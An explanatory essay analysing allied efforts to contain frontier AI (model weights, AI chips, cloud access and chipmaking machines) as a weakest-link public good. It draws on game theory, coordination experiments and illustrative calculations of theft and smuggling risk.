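# Frontier AI containment as a weakest-link public good among allies

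## What the allies are guarding and why one lapse affects all

Frontier AI containment is the effort to keep the most capable artificial intelligence systems, and the means of building them, away from actors their holders do not trust, such as rival states, criminals or terrorists. It takes several countries because none has everything needed to build these systems. Companies in the United States train many of the leading models, but the chips they run on come mostly from factories in Taiwan, the fast memory beside those chips comes largely from South Korea, and one Dutch company makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The allied governments that try to contain AI together, and the firms under their law, form a coalition, whether or not they have signed an agreement.

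An adversary who wants a secret the allies share needs to get it from only one of them. If one laboratory or customs office is careless, the precautions everyone else took do little good. Where this is so, the allies' shared safety is what economists call a weakest-link public good, a shared benefit whose level equals the smallest contribution any participant makes. Whether AI containment works this way is not obvious, and depends first on what there is to steal.

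### What could leak

The most valuable item the allies are guarding is a trained model's weights, the very long list of numbers that makes up the model. The weights are also the easiest item to carry, and whoever copies them has the model. Finding the right numbers takes a great deal of money and computing, but copying them takes almost none. Nobody can recall a stolen copy, and the thief can run it where the company that trained it cannot watch for misuse or cut the user off.

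Weights are of little use without compute, the advanced chips and data centres that developers use to train and run models. Chips leak through smuggling, for instance when a middleman in a permitted country orders them and ships them on. One smuggled chip is of little use for training a large model, so this kind of leak builds up over many shipments.

A developer can also get compute without owning chips by renting time in a distant data centre. No goods cross a border, so customs officers have nothing to inspect. According to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026), control over cloud access can become a bottleneck separate from physical ownership of the chips. Users can similarly rent a finished model, sending it requests through a paid connection (an API) without seeing its weights.

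The allies are also guarding the machines that make the chips. A leak of these machines takes the longest to do harm and is perhaps the hardest to undo, because a country that acquires the machines and learns to use them can make its own chips and has less need to smuggle or rent them.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes treating AI as a matter of national security and compares AI chips to the uranium of the nuclear age. It recommends that states know where high-end chips are, guard the weights of the most advanced models, and give AI companies reasons to detect malicious users. These measures are aimed at "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states; against great powers, the strategy relies on the threat of sabotage. American chip controls, by contrast, aim to deny China the computing power for next-generation AI and advanced military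 uses, according to *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work* (Park, 2026). The difference matters for a coalition because an ally may fully support keeping AI from terrorists but be much less willing to restrict China when China is its biggest customer.

### Two recent warnings

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026), two leading American AI companies, announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They found them while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the newer "post-quantum" standards, which both firms plan to adopt for their own systems by the first half of 2027. In the meantime they have restricted access to the findings and tightened security around their most capable models,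 and they are not publishing their methods.

This is containment on a small scale, with two firms holding the same kind of secret while everyone else needs time to replace the old cryptography. If one firm lets its findings out, the other's caution cannot restore that time. An intruder might also try to steal the models, since anyone with a copy could perhaps run the same search. The companies argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, which is a more modest and believable aim than permanent secrecy. Neither claimed that secrecy would last, and they wrote that "American labs are not the only research labs".

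The other warning concerns capabilities that have already spread. In *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026), published on 24 November by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), three officials reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks. According to *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026), the officials said that attackers take software written by security testers, which lets AI agents probe defences, and combine it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Johnson also relates a case from the security firm CrowdStrike, in which an attacker asked a model to find a way into a healthcare organisation in Argentina and gave it hardly any further instruction. After 90 minutes the agent had found and exploited a flaw.

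The NCSC also said that none of the weaknesses was new and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen, according to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The rise in attacks is therefore poor evidence that anyone has stolen a frontier model, but better evidence of how attackers get access to AI models. Developers of open models choose to publish the weights, so a coalition can't close that route by being more careful. Illegally resold access usually starts with an account or a key that somebody failed to check or protect, so a more careful company might have made a difference.

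### Who holds which part

Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, measured how concentrated the supply of each input is, using an index that competition authorities apply to mergers. The index is the sum of the squares of each supplier's percentage market share. A single supplier gives 100² = 10,000, and four equal suppliers give 4 × 25² = 2,500. American authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The shares below are mostly market figures for 2025.

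| Input | Who supplies it | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits | ASML (Netherlands), the only maker | about 10,000 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins logic and memory into a working AI chip | TSMC (Taiwan), about 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | 4,174 |
| AI chips, by designer | Nvidia (United States), about 86% | none given |
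| Cloud computing | Amazon, Microsoft and Google (United States), 63% together | 1,410 |
| Leading models, by use | About a dozen developers, the largest with 19% | about 1,150 |

Akimitsu also puts Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic chip manufacturing at 92 percent, though that figure comes from a 2021 study and may be out of date. Japan does not appear in the table, but its firms make other equipment that chip factories need. The cloud figures count revenue by the company that sells the service and do not show where the data centres are. This matters because the host country is partly responsible for protecting a data centre that an American firm runs abroad.

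None of these holders is self-sufficient. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) describes how American designers depend on Asian factories and memory chips, and how those factories depend on foreign machines and materials. Park concludes that Washington cannot substantially slow China's progress without the allies that make memory chips and chipmaking equipment.

Some of the allies have already joined Pax Silica, a group the United States launched to secure the supply chains for chips and AI. Its members include Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Australia, Israel, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates, according to Bits&Chips' *The Netherlands joins US-led push to secure AI and chip supply chains*. Taiwan is not an official member, despite its weight in the table.

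Of the things the coalition guards, it has the least control over models. In 2025 Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in the sample that Akimitsu uses, and American organisations released 68. In July 2026 Chinese models with published weights accounted for about 66 percent of the activity on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models. That figure covers one platform for one month and does not measure worldwide use, but it is enough to show that an outside supplier, a country or firm beyond the coalition that can provide the same capability, is a real possibility for models. The same is not true, so far, of the most advanced lithography machines. This difference matters because guarding something is worthwhile only to the extent that an adversary cannot get an equivalent elsewhere.

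The allies' main legal tool is the export control, which requires a firm to get its government's licence before sending listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. For example, the Dutch government did not renew the licence ASML needed for a shipment to SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker, according to Clingendael's *Dutch semiconductor interests in Asia* (2023). Governments wrote such rules with goods in mind, but in June 2026 the US Commerce Department applied them to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called this step unprecedented.

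The financial cost of export controls falls unevenly. When the United States persuaded Japan to restrict exports of key chipmaking equipment in 2023, Park writes, some policymakers and business leaders in Tokyo feared that the move would provoke Beijing and hurt firms that rely heavily on Chinese customers. The fear of retaliation has some basis, since China produces about 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in chips, and banned gallium exports to the United States in 2024.

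### A shared good, and three ways of contributing to it

When a Japanese toolmaker turns away a Chinese order, it bears the loss itself, but any resulting safety benefits every ally, including those that turned away nothing. Economists call such a benefit a public good, meaning that one person's enjoyment of it leaves no less for others and it is hard to exclude anyone. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) considers whether the idea fits AI safety worldwide, drawing lessons from climate change, nuclear safety and global health. Containment among allies is a narrower case, in which the good is that a given adversary does not obtain a given capability.

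Public goods invite free riding: enjoying the benefits while leaving others to provide them. A government that skimps on export inspectors saves money immediately and may hope that its neighbours' inspectors will catch the smugglers. Whether that hope is reasonable depends on how the countries' contributions combine.

Economists traditionally assumed that contributions to a public good add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that in practice they often combine in other ways. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, later analyzed three rules for how individual efforts determine the reliability and security of computer systems. Let x₁, x₂ and x₃ be the security efforts of three allies, meaning whatever each does to prevent leaks.

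Under the first rule, the shared level is the sum, x₁ + x₂ + x₃. When friends push a stalled car, for example, every push helps, and a strong one makes up for a weak one.

Sometimes only the largest contribution matters, max(x₁, x₂, x₃). At a picnic one good corkscrew serves everybody, and a second adds nothing.

In the weakest-link case, the level of the public good equals the smallest contribution, min(x₁, x₂, x₃). If one tenant in a block of flats leaves the shared street door unlocked, that tenant determines how safe the building is, however careful the others are. Hirshleifer described this as each individual having a veto on the total.

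Suppose three allies make efforts of 8, 6 and 1 on a common scale. Their protection is 15 if it depends on the sum of their efforts, 8 if it depends on the largest and 1 if it depends on the smallest. If the most careful ally goes from 8 to 10, the sum rises to 17 and the largest to 10, but the smallest stays at 1, so the extra effort adds no protection under the weakest-link rule. The same two units from the least careful ally would have raised the smallest from 1 to 3. A government that believes the weakest-link rule applies therefore has good reason to worry about an ally's customs office before strengthening its own controls. It needs to be right about the rule, though, because Varian notes that many real systems mix the three, and under the sum those two units add the same protection whichever ally supplies them.

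To predict what the allies will do, economists look for a Nash equilibrium: a set of choices, one for each participant, where no participant could do better by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone. If all the other tenants in a building leave the street door unlocked, a tenant gains nothing by locking it behind her, so leaving it unlocked can be an equilibrium even if everyone fears burglars. Locking it can be one too, if each tenant minds burglars more than fumbling for keys. Working out how low the shared level of security can settle, and what might raise it, requires mathematics.

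Sovereign allies have no higher authority to complain to when one of them is careless, and their record of keeping shared controls is mixed. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, and members broke its controls. If the safety of all the allies depends on the least careful one, can the others identify it, and then threaten it, pay it or exclude it?

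## How a shared good set by its least careful contributor behaves

Hirshleifer introduced the weakest-link rule with a story about Anarchia, a low-lying island protected by a ring of connected dikes. As retold in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game* (Cartwright, Gillet and van Vugt, 2013), each citizen decides privately how strong a dike to build on their own land, and if the weakest one breaks, the sea floods everybody. If x₁, ..., xₙ are the strengths of the n dikes, the island's protection is X = min(x₁, ..., xₙ).

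A citizen of Anarchia might build a weak dike because she expects a neighbour's to be weak, which would make a strong one a waste of money. Or she might live on the island's only hill and not much mind a flood. The dike looks the same in both cases, but only the first citizen would build higher if she trusted her neighbours to do the same.

### Three allies with different stakes

Allies face the same choice, with security effort in place of dikes. Suppose that each ally's payoff is

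bX − x²/2

where X is the shared level of protection, x is the ally's own effort and b is its stake, meaning how much one more unit of shared protection is worth to it. The cost, x²/2, rises faster and faster. Going from 0 to 1 costs half a unit and going from 1 to 2 costs one and a half, much as locking the server room is cheaper than vetting everyone who enters it.

The level of effort an ally would like everyone to make equals its stake, b. If the others do at least as much as it does, its own effort x sets the level, and its payoff is bx − x²/2. A little more effort then brings benefits at the rate b and costs at the rate x, so the ally wants to do more until x = b.

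If another ally does less than an ally's preferred level, that ally's best reply is to match the lowest level among the others. Effort above that level adds cost without adding protection, and effort below it gives up more protection than it saves in cost. In equilibrium, therefore, all allies choose the same level, and none exceeds the level it prefers. Every common level from zero up to the smallest b meets these conditions. *Weak links, good shots and other public good games* (Cornes and Hartley, 2007) proves the same result for a much wider class of preferences.

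Now take three allies with stakes of 12, 6 and 2. The table gives their payoffs if all three make the same effort.

| Common level X | Ally 1 (b = 12) | Ally 2 (b = 6) | Ally 3 (b = 2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 11.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 | 18.5 |
| 2 | 22 | 10 | 2 | 34 |
| 4 | 40 | 16 | 0 | 56 |
| 6 | 54 | 18 | −6 | 66 |
| 6.7 | 57.8 | 17.8 | −8.9 | 66.7 |
| 12 | 72 | 0 | −48 | 24 |

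The equilibria run from 0 to 2, because ally 3 will not go above 2. Every ally gains as X rises within that range, so the best equilibrium is X = 2, with payoffs of 22, 10 and 2. Above 2, ally 3's payoff falls with every step, and at 4 it is no better off than if nobody protected anything.

The allies' total payoff, though, keeps rising until X = 20/3, or about 6.7. The three payoffs add up to 20X − 3X²/2, so one more unit of protection is worth 20 to the allies together and costs them 3X. The joint optimum is where the two are equal.

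Ally 1 cannot bring the shared level up to its preferred 12 by raising only its own effort. If it raises its effort to 12 while ally 3 stays at 2, the shared level stays at 2 and ally 1's payoff falls from 22 to −48.

### Low expectations and low stakes

The allies can end up with too little protection because each expects the others to be careless. If all three make no effort solely because each expects none from the others, they miss out on a total of 34 that they could have had without any of them acting against its own interest. Economists call this coordination failure. It should be easy to fix, since all the allies want to fix it and each needs only a good reason to believe that the others will do their part.

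Trust does not help with the other problem, unequal stakes. Allies that have reached X = 2 are still 32.7 short of the joint optimum, and they stay there because ally 3 does not want to go further. Hirshleifer diagrammed this kind of conflict of interest for two parties in a 1985 correction to his original paper, and pointed out that between their preferred levels "one party can gain only at the expense of" the other. Allies 1 and 2 would gain more from a move to 6.7 than ally 3 would lose, so they could pay ally 3 to agree to it and still be better off.

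In practice it may be hard to tell whether an ally wants little protection or is waiting for the others, because an ally that wants little can say it is waiting. The two problems also make each other worse. Suppose that nobody is making any effort and the allies are considering a move to 2, and let q be the probability an ally gives to both of the others making the move. An ally that moves spends 2 whatever the others do, and gets 2b only if they both move too, so moving is worthwhile only if q is greater than 1/b. That threshold is 1/12 for ally 1, 1/6 for ally 2 and 1/2 for ally 3. Ally 3, which has the least at stake, therefore needs the most confidence in the others, and is probably the ally they trust least to move.

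### Why free riding is weaker here

When contributions add up, an ally that contributes nothing still benefits from what the others provide. Under the weakest-link rule it can't, because contributing nothing reduces the shared level to zero for every ally, including itself. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1987), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest-Link/Best-Shot Models of Public Goods*, note that people free ride far less than the traditional theory predicts, and suggest that this may be partly because contributions do not always add up.

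If three allies each have a stake of 6, their best equilibrium under the weakest-link rule is X = 6. This is also their joint optimum, since another unit of protection is worth 18 to the three together and costs them 3X. The two match because each ally pays for its own part of every extra unit and weighs that cost against its own benefit.

If efforts add up instead, with the same payoffs, an ally that adds one unit pays for all of it but gets only a third of the benefit. Each ally stops at 6 units, for a total of 18. One more unit from any ally is worth 6 to each of the three, or 18 in all, so the best outcome for the group is 18 units each, for a total of 54. The allies therefore provide a third of the best total, and ten equal allies would provide a tenth.

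When the shared good depends on the sum of everyone's effort, Varian assumes that each further unit of total effort is worth less than the last but costs the same. He finds that the ally with the highest ratio of benefit to cost then makes all the effort and the others make none. Under the weakest-link rule with identical participants, he finds that voluntary effort equals the joint optimum, regardless of the number of participants.

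This advantage depends on the allies being alike. With stakes of 12, 6 and 2, the best weakest-link equilibrium provides 2 out of an ideal 6.7, or 30 percent. If the same allies' efforts were added together instead, they would provide 20 out of an ideal 60, or 33 percent. The weakest-link rule removes the temptation to free-ride, but it also lets the ally with the smallest stake set the level, and in this example the second effect cancels the first.

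When allies differ, adding members makes containment less reliable. Each new ally may have very little at stake or face very high costs, and extra effort by the others can't make up for that. Varian finds that when participants' costs vary, adding participants makes a system less reliable if reliability depends on the weakest link, but more reliable if it depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, because each new participant may be able to do the job at low cost.

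### What people do when they cannot talk

The theory doesn't determine which of the many equilibria people will reach. Hirshleifer expected the best one, since everyone prefers it. Varian supports this expectation for cases where the participants move in turn. If ally 1 publicly goes to level 2, ally 2 gains by matching it, and ally 3, seeing both, gains by matching them too. Ally 1 can foresee this, so it has no reason to start lower or higher.

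In Harrison and Hirshleifer's two-player experiments, participants who moved in sequence made choices that strongly confirmed the theory under all three rules (the sum, the smallest and the largest contribution). When they chose at the same time by sealed bid, they made only partial progress towards the theoretical ideal. Cartwright and colleagues write that these optimistic results held up fairly well with three players but not with larger groups.

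*Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) reported the experiment that changed economists' minds. *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (Crawford, 1991) describes the design in detail. In groups of 14 to 16, students each chose an effort from 1 to 7, without talking, for up to ten rounds. After each round they learned only the lowest effort in the group. A student earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own.

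Each student earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 earned 10 cents. All seven common levels were equilibria and all the students had the same stake, so nobody had a reason to want a common level below 7.

Effort varied widely in the first round, but within ten rounds 72 percent of the students had still fallen to the lowest level. The experimenters then made effort free for some of the groups, and by the fifth round 96 percent were choosing 7. When they restored the cost, 84 percent fell to the lowest effort within five rounds. The students evidently understood the game, but recent success did not keep their effort high once someone else's mistake could cost them money again.

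Pairs behaved differently under the same payoffs. Of the students who kept the same partner, 90 percent reached the highest effort within seven rounds. When the experimenters changed partners every round, effort showed no clear trend.

Some arithmetic explains much of the gap. Suppose a student is choosing between 7 and 1 and thinks everyone else is too. Choosing 7 gains 60 cents if all the others choose 7 and loses 60 cents if any of them chooses 1, so it pays only if the chance that they all choose 7 is better than even. A single partner therefore has to be more than 50 percent likely to choose 7. With fifteen others who choose independently, each has to be more than 95 percent likely to do so. In a coalition of three, the figure is 71 percent for each of the other two.

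Crawford explains how the collapse proceeds by supposing that people drift towards whichever choice has recently brought a higher return. In a large group, a single low choice is enough to give low effort the higher return for everyone, so high effort survives only if everyone always chooses it. If people meet in random pairs instead, a few careless people lower the average return to high effort only a little, so high effort can last.

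Van Huyck and his co-workers also ran games in which earnings depended on the group's median effort. Groups of nine settled at or near the first round's median and did not sink to the bottom. Devetag and Ortmann (2006) point out in *When and Why?* that the two games also had different penalties for being out of step, which included losses in the median game. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the weakest-link rule alone causes the collapse.

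### How much of the collapse would survive among governments

Other researchers have repeated the collapse many times, with groups as small as six. Devetag and Ortmann nevertheless conclude from their survey that coordination failure is "likely to be the exception rather than the rule", inside the laboratory and outside it. They list many changes that prevent it. It helps if the group is small, partners stay together, effort is a small burden compared with the reward for success, or people can announce what they intend to do. It also helps to start with a small, successful group and add members one at a time, provided the newcomers know the group's history. They argue that most of these changes make the laboratory more like ordinary life.

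Several of them describe allied governments well, since these are few in number, deal with one another for decades and talk constantly. Fifteen strangers who don't talk are a poor model of such a group, and the pairs who kept their partners are probably a better one. In one respect, though, allies are worse placed than the students, who always learned the true lowest effort after each round. An ally rarely learns how careful another ally's customs officers have been.

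Powerful allies like to think they can solve this problem by setting an example. Cartwright and his co-authors tested that remedy in groups of four with the same payoffs as van Huyck's, letting one member choose first while the rest watched. In a fair number of groups the leader chose a high effort and the others followed, but in most groups efficiency stayed low despite the leader's efforts. It made no difference whether the leader had volunteered or been picked at random. Cartwright's team blamed the leaders more than the followers. A leader still has to guess what three others will do, while each follower has to guess about only two.

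Because these experiments gave everyone the same stake, they are evidence about low expectations of others but not about ally 3, which would stop at 2 even if every other ally contributed fully.

### Not knowing how much is enough

In the model, a little more effort always adds a little more safety. In practice, a defence often either keeps a given thief out or does not, and the defenders do not know in advance how much effort is enough. Carlsson, Ek and Lange (2024) studied this in *One bad apple spoils the barrel?* with 580 students in Vienna, in groups of ten.

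Each student had 20 tokens to keep or contribute, and everyone in a group lost €15 if the group failed to reach a threshold. The weakest-link rule required every member to reach the threshold individually, while the sum rule counted only the group's total. Some groups knew the exact threshold, and others knew only the range from which a computer would draw it. The students played once without communicating, then again in new groups after each had made a non-binding pledge. The table gives the average chance of reaching the threshold.

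| Rule | Threshold | Without pledges | With pledges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest link | 15 each | 30% | 90% |
| Weakest link | somewhere from 10 to 20 each | 2% | 15% |
| Sum | 150 in total | 30% | 60% |
| Sum | somewhere from 100 to 200 in total | 37% | 50% |

With a known threshold and a round of pledges, the weakest-link groups did better than the groups whose contributions were added together. Everyone knew the threshold was 15, and 99 percent of the students gave at least that much. When the threshold was uncertain, even within a narrow range of 14 to 16, the success rate with pledges fell to 46 percent.

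The average contribution hardly changed under the wide range, but a few people gave little. Seventeen percent contributed fewer than 15 tokens, including 5 percent who gave nothing. If such people were randomly assigned to groups of ten, only about 16 percent of groups would contain none of them. The other members could partly make up for them under the sum rule, but not under the weakest-link rule.

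Standard theory had suggested the opposite. Carlsson and colleagues calculate that, if participants care only about average earnings, the wide range should destroy cooperation under the sum rule, because one person's tokens then barely change the odds. The weakest-link game still has an equilibrium at every level from 10 to 20, and the trouble seems to have come from having eleven reasonable levels to choose from.

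The weakest-link effect is large, though it rests on only eight to ten groups per version of the game. The result for the sum rule is less secure, because earlier experiments by Barrett and Dannenberg, with a similar design, found that uncertainty cut success under that rule from 80 percent to 7 percent. Carlsson's team could not fully explain the disagreement, but they noticed that their students mostly kept their pledges, while students in the earlier experiments had not.

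Allies may benefit a good deal from agreeing on a definite standard, even if nobody is sure it is the right one. Varian makes a related point about the law, where a stated level of due care helps people settle on one of many possible equilibria. With a shared standard, each ally knows what the others consider enough, though not whether it will stop a determined spy service.

### When each ally knows only its own costs

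In the model so far, the allies know one another's stakes and costs. In practice, a government has some idea of what tighter security costs its own firms but can only guess at what it costs an ally's firms. High costs have the same effect in the model as a low stake. If every level of effort costs an ally three times as much, it prefers a third of the level, so ally 3 might care as much as ally 2 but have a weak customs service.

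Suppose two allies each gain 6 per unit of shared security, which is set by the lower of their two levels. Each ally is equally likely to have low costs, where a level of x costs x²/2, or high costs, which are three times as large, and each knows only its own. An ally with low costs would like a level of 6, and an ally with high costs would like a level of 2. But an ally with low costs knows there is a 50% chance that the other will stop at 2, which would make any effort above 2 useless. That extra effort is therefore worth an average of 3 per unit, so the ally stops at 3. If both allies turn out to have low costs, they end up at 3 when both would have preferred 6.

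Barbieri and Malueg (2019), in *On the voluntary provision of "weakest-link" public goods*, analyse games of this kind in general. They find that in the best equilibrium, everybody benefits if even one participant's costs are likely to be lower. In the example, if one ally becomes more likely to have low security costs, it will be careful more often, which gives its partner more reason to be careful too.

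They also find that making participants more alike can leave them worse off. In the two-ally example, if both allies are certain to have costs of twice x²/2, each can expect a payoff of 9. If each ally's multiple is equally likely to be 1 or 3, which has the same average, the expected payoff drops to 8.25. But with equal chances of 0.5 or 3.5, it rises to about 9.6, because two allies that both have very low security costs will protect themselves very well. Whether differences hurt depends on how large they are and what form they take.

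An obvious remedy is for the two allies to tell each other their costs. In the example, an ally with expensive security gains nothing by hiding this, since the level will be 2 whatever it says. An ally that hoped for compensation would have more reason to exaggerate its costs. Barbieri and Malueg show that such talk can bring large gains, and so can passing on better technology. But talk may be useless if the participants can send only crude messages, and sharing technology may be futile if costs do not follow a certain regular pattern.

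### Between the minimum and the sum

Few real defences are exactly as strong as their smallest contribution. A thief who gets past one ally's careless guard may still meet another ally's careful one, so the careful ally's work adds some protection. To describe such cases, Hirshleifer ranked the contributions from smallest to largest and gave each a weight, with the heaviest on the smallest. With three contributors, weights of 1, 0 and 0 give the weakest-link rule, and weights of 1, 1 and 1 give the sum.

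With weights of 1, ½ and ¼ applied from the lowest effort to the highest, the earlier efforts of 8, 6 and 1 produce a level of 1 + 3 + 2 = 6, between the minimum of 1 and the sum of 15. Another unit of effort from the most careful ally now raises the level by a quarter of a unit, which may or may not be worthwhile, while another unit from the least careful raises it by a whole unit.

Cornes and Hartley studied a smoother family of rules, X = (x₁^ρ + ... + xₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ). At ρ = 1 this is the sum, and as ρ falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. For the rules in between, they find only one equilibrium in which anybody makes an effort, which removes the problem of choosing among many. For identical participants, they prove that as the rule approaches the minimum, this equilibrium generally ends up lower than the best equilibrium under the minimum rule, and that it gets worse as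 participants join.

Free riding returns if the minimum rule is even slightly blurred. Under the exact minimum, an ally that slackens a little lowers the shared level by the full amount. If the rule is blurred, the others' efforts cover part of the lapse, so the level falls by only a fraction of the ally's cut and the ally loses less by slackening. When all the allies' efforts are nearly equal, these fractions add up to one, because raising every effort by one unit raises the level by one unit.

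Each of the three allies gains s × b from another unit of effort, where s is its share and b is its stake, and gives up X to provide it, so it stops where s = X/b. The three shares must add up to one, so X/12 + X/6 + X/2 = 1, which gives X = 4/3. Under the exact minimum, they could have reached 2. Three allies with equal stakes of 6 lose much more, falling from 6 to 2.

The allies have two reasons to doubt the simple weakest-link model. They may not reach the best equilibrium even if they trust one another completely, and extra effort by the most careful ally may still help. How much weight to give each reason depends on what the allies are protecting and how a thief would try to steal it.

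## Which parts of AI containment depend on the least careful ally

A stolen model and a smuggled chip do different kinds of harm, so a single rule is unlikely to describe both. The weakest-link rule is close to accurate for model weights, accurate for chipmaking machines under certain conditions, and least accurate for chips. The allies' care matters little for anything an adversary can get outside the coalition.

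### Stolen weights

A thief who has copied a model from one holder does not need to rob the others. *Artificial Influence* (2023), a paper on AI-driven persuasion, notes that an attacker can spread copies of stolen weights across the internet, which nobody can do with stolen centrifuges or uranium ore. Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison of chips to uranium would therefore not work for weights.

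Suppose that five organisations hold copies of the same model, and let p be the chance that thieves succeed against a given holder within a year. If success against one holder has no bearing on success against another, the chance that no copy leaks is

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)

If four holders each have a 1% chance of theft and a fifth has a 20% chance, the chance of no theft is 0.99⁴ × 0.8, or about 0.77, so the chance of at least one theft is about 23%. The table shows how various changes would affect that risk.

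| Change | Risk in one year | Risk over five years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23% | 73% |
| The four careful holders halve their risk to 0.5% | 22% | 70% |
| The four careful holders eliminate their risk | 20% | 67% |
| The careless holder halves its risk to 10% | 14% | 52% |
| The careless holder gets down to 1% | 5% | 22% |
| A sixth holder joins, with a risk of 1% | 24% | 75% |

A modest improvement in how the one careless holder protects its model weights would do more good than perfect security at the four careful holders. This is close to what the weakest-link rule predicts.

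Every holder adds some risk, so the match isn't exact. Under a true minimum rule, a sixth holder as careful as the first four would make no difference. Here it adds a little under one percentage point, and 22 such holders would together be about as risky as the single careless one. A coalition with no careless members could still lose a model by keeping too many copies of it.

Under the minimum rule, an ally with a careless partner gains nothing by being more careful than that partner. With model weights, an ally's precautions are useful whenever nobody else has a leak, which in the example is 78% of the time for each careful holder. If the careless holder cut its risk of a leak to 1%, the figure would be 96%. One careless partner therefore reduces the benefit of the others' precautions by about a fifth, so a collapse like the one in van Huyck's experiments is less likely. Free riding is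 more likely, as it is whenever the outcome doesn't depend only on the least careful member.

How closely the risk follows a minimum rule also depends on the thief. A spy service that can mount only one serious operation a year would target the careless holder and succeed 20% of the time, whatever the other four did. The risk would also be 20% if every method that worked against a careful holder also worked against the careless one. If no two thefts happened in the same year, the five risks would add up to 24%. These percentages are only illustrative, but the careless holder accounts for most of the risk in all these cases.

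Running a stolen model takes chips, but far fewer than training one. *Artificial Influence* reported in 2023 that anyone could run an open model the size of GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020, on rented chips for less than $20 an hour. Training GPT-3 had probably cost millions. Today's largest models need more hardware. According to *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026), the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights. At one byte each, they would take up three terabytes, far more than the memory of a home computer. Chip controls might therefore stop a small criminal group from using a stolen model of that size, but they would hardly stop a state that already has data centres.

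### Smuggled chips and resold access

The number of chips that reach an adversary matters. Suppose four allies each let 1,000 through a year and a fifth lets through 20,000, for a total of 24,000. Halving the four careful allies' leaks would cut the total to 22,000, while halving only the fifth's would cut it to 14,000.

These numbers look like the ones for weights because the combined effect of several small risks is close to their sum. But partial success is worth more against chip smuggling than against the theft of weights. A customs service that stops half the smuggled chips denies the adversary half the computing power they would have provided, whereas a laboratory loses its model even if it stops one of two thieves.

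Chips do the most harm once an adversary has enough of them for a large training run. If that takes 60,000 chips and the adversary can't make its own, it will have enough in two and a half years if 24,000 leak to it each year. The four careful allies can together add about three months to that by halving their leaks, and the careless one can add almost two years by halving its own. Every ally's effort therefore delays the adversary somewhat, which would not be true under the weakest-link rule.

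This assumes that smugglers don't change their routes. If they respond to a crackdown in one country by moving some orders to another, total smuggling falls by less. If they can move every order, it doesn't fall until the last lax country tightens its controls, and chips would follow something close to the weakest-link rule. Real smuggling probably lies between these cases, because new routes take time to set up and a small country would attract attention if it suddenly ordered tens of thousands of chips.

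A single lax route can let through many chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. At $30,000 a chip, that would be 100,000 chips. For comparison, one American supplier, Broadcom, shipped roughly 800,000 AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Our latest work*, a list of findings from the research group Epoch AI.

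Smuggling matters less as China's own chips improve. In November 2026 Epoch AI estimated that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia, which uses the company's Ascend chips, had 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. One site is weak evidence of China's total output, but the gap is large enough to suggest that foreign chips are still well worth smuggling.

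An adversary can also do without chips by buying access to a model that runs on someone else's. Feldman (2026) reports in *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* that a network of resellers illegally sells access to top American models in China. These leaks add up as chips do, because each account allows only limited use. They are easier to stop, however, because a company can close a resold account once it discovers it. Careless screening of customers therefore does less lasting damage than a failure to protect model weights.

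### Chipmaking machines

A buyer who needs a machine goes to whichever supplier will sell one. If a lax supplier's machine meets the buyer's needs, the other suppliers lose sales by refusing to sell, without protecting anyone. This is the weakest-link rule, but it depends on two conditions.

A lax supplier can fully undo the other suppliers' restrictions only if it has enough capacity to meet the buyer's demand. If a Chinese chipmaker wants 50 machines and the only willing supplier can build 10, the other suppliers' refusals still deny it 40.

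The lax supplier's machine must also be a real substitute. ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, so they have no substitute. With only one contributor, the smallest contribution is also the largest and the total. Containment here therefore depends only on the safeguards of ASML and the governments that can direct it.

Older machines print with deep-ultraviolet light, which has a longer wavelength and so produces coarser patterns. According to Just Security's *It Takes More Than Two to Tango*, the United States agreed with the Netherlands and Japan in 2023 to ban sales of the most advanced deep-ultraviolet immersion machines to China and to require licences for older immersion models. The Dutch government took time to change its rules, and Chinese firms used the delay to stockpile the older models, which they could buy without a licence until September 2024. They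 have since used them to make more advanced chips through multi-patterning, printing a fine layer in several coarser passes.

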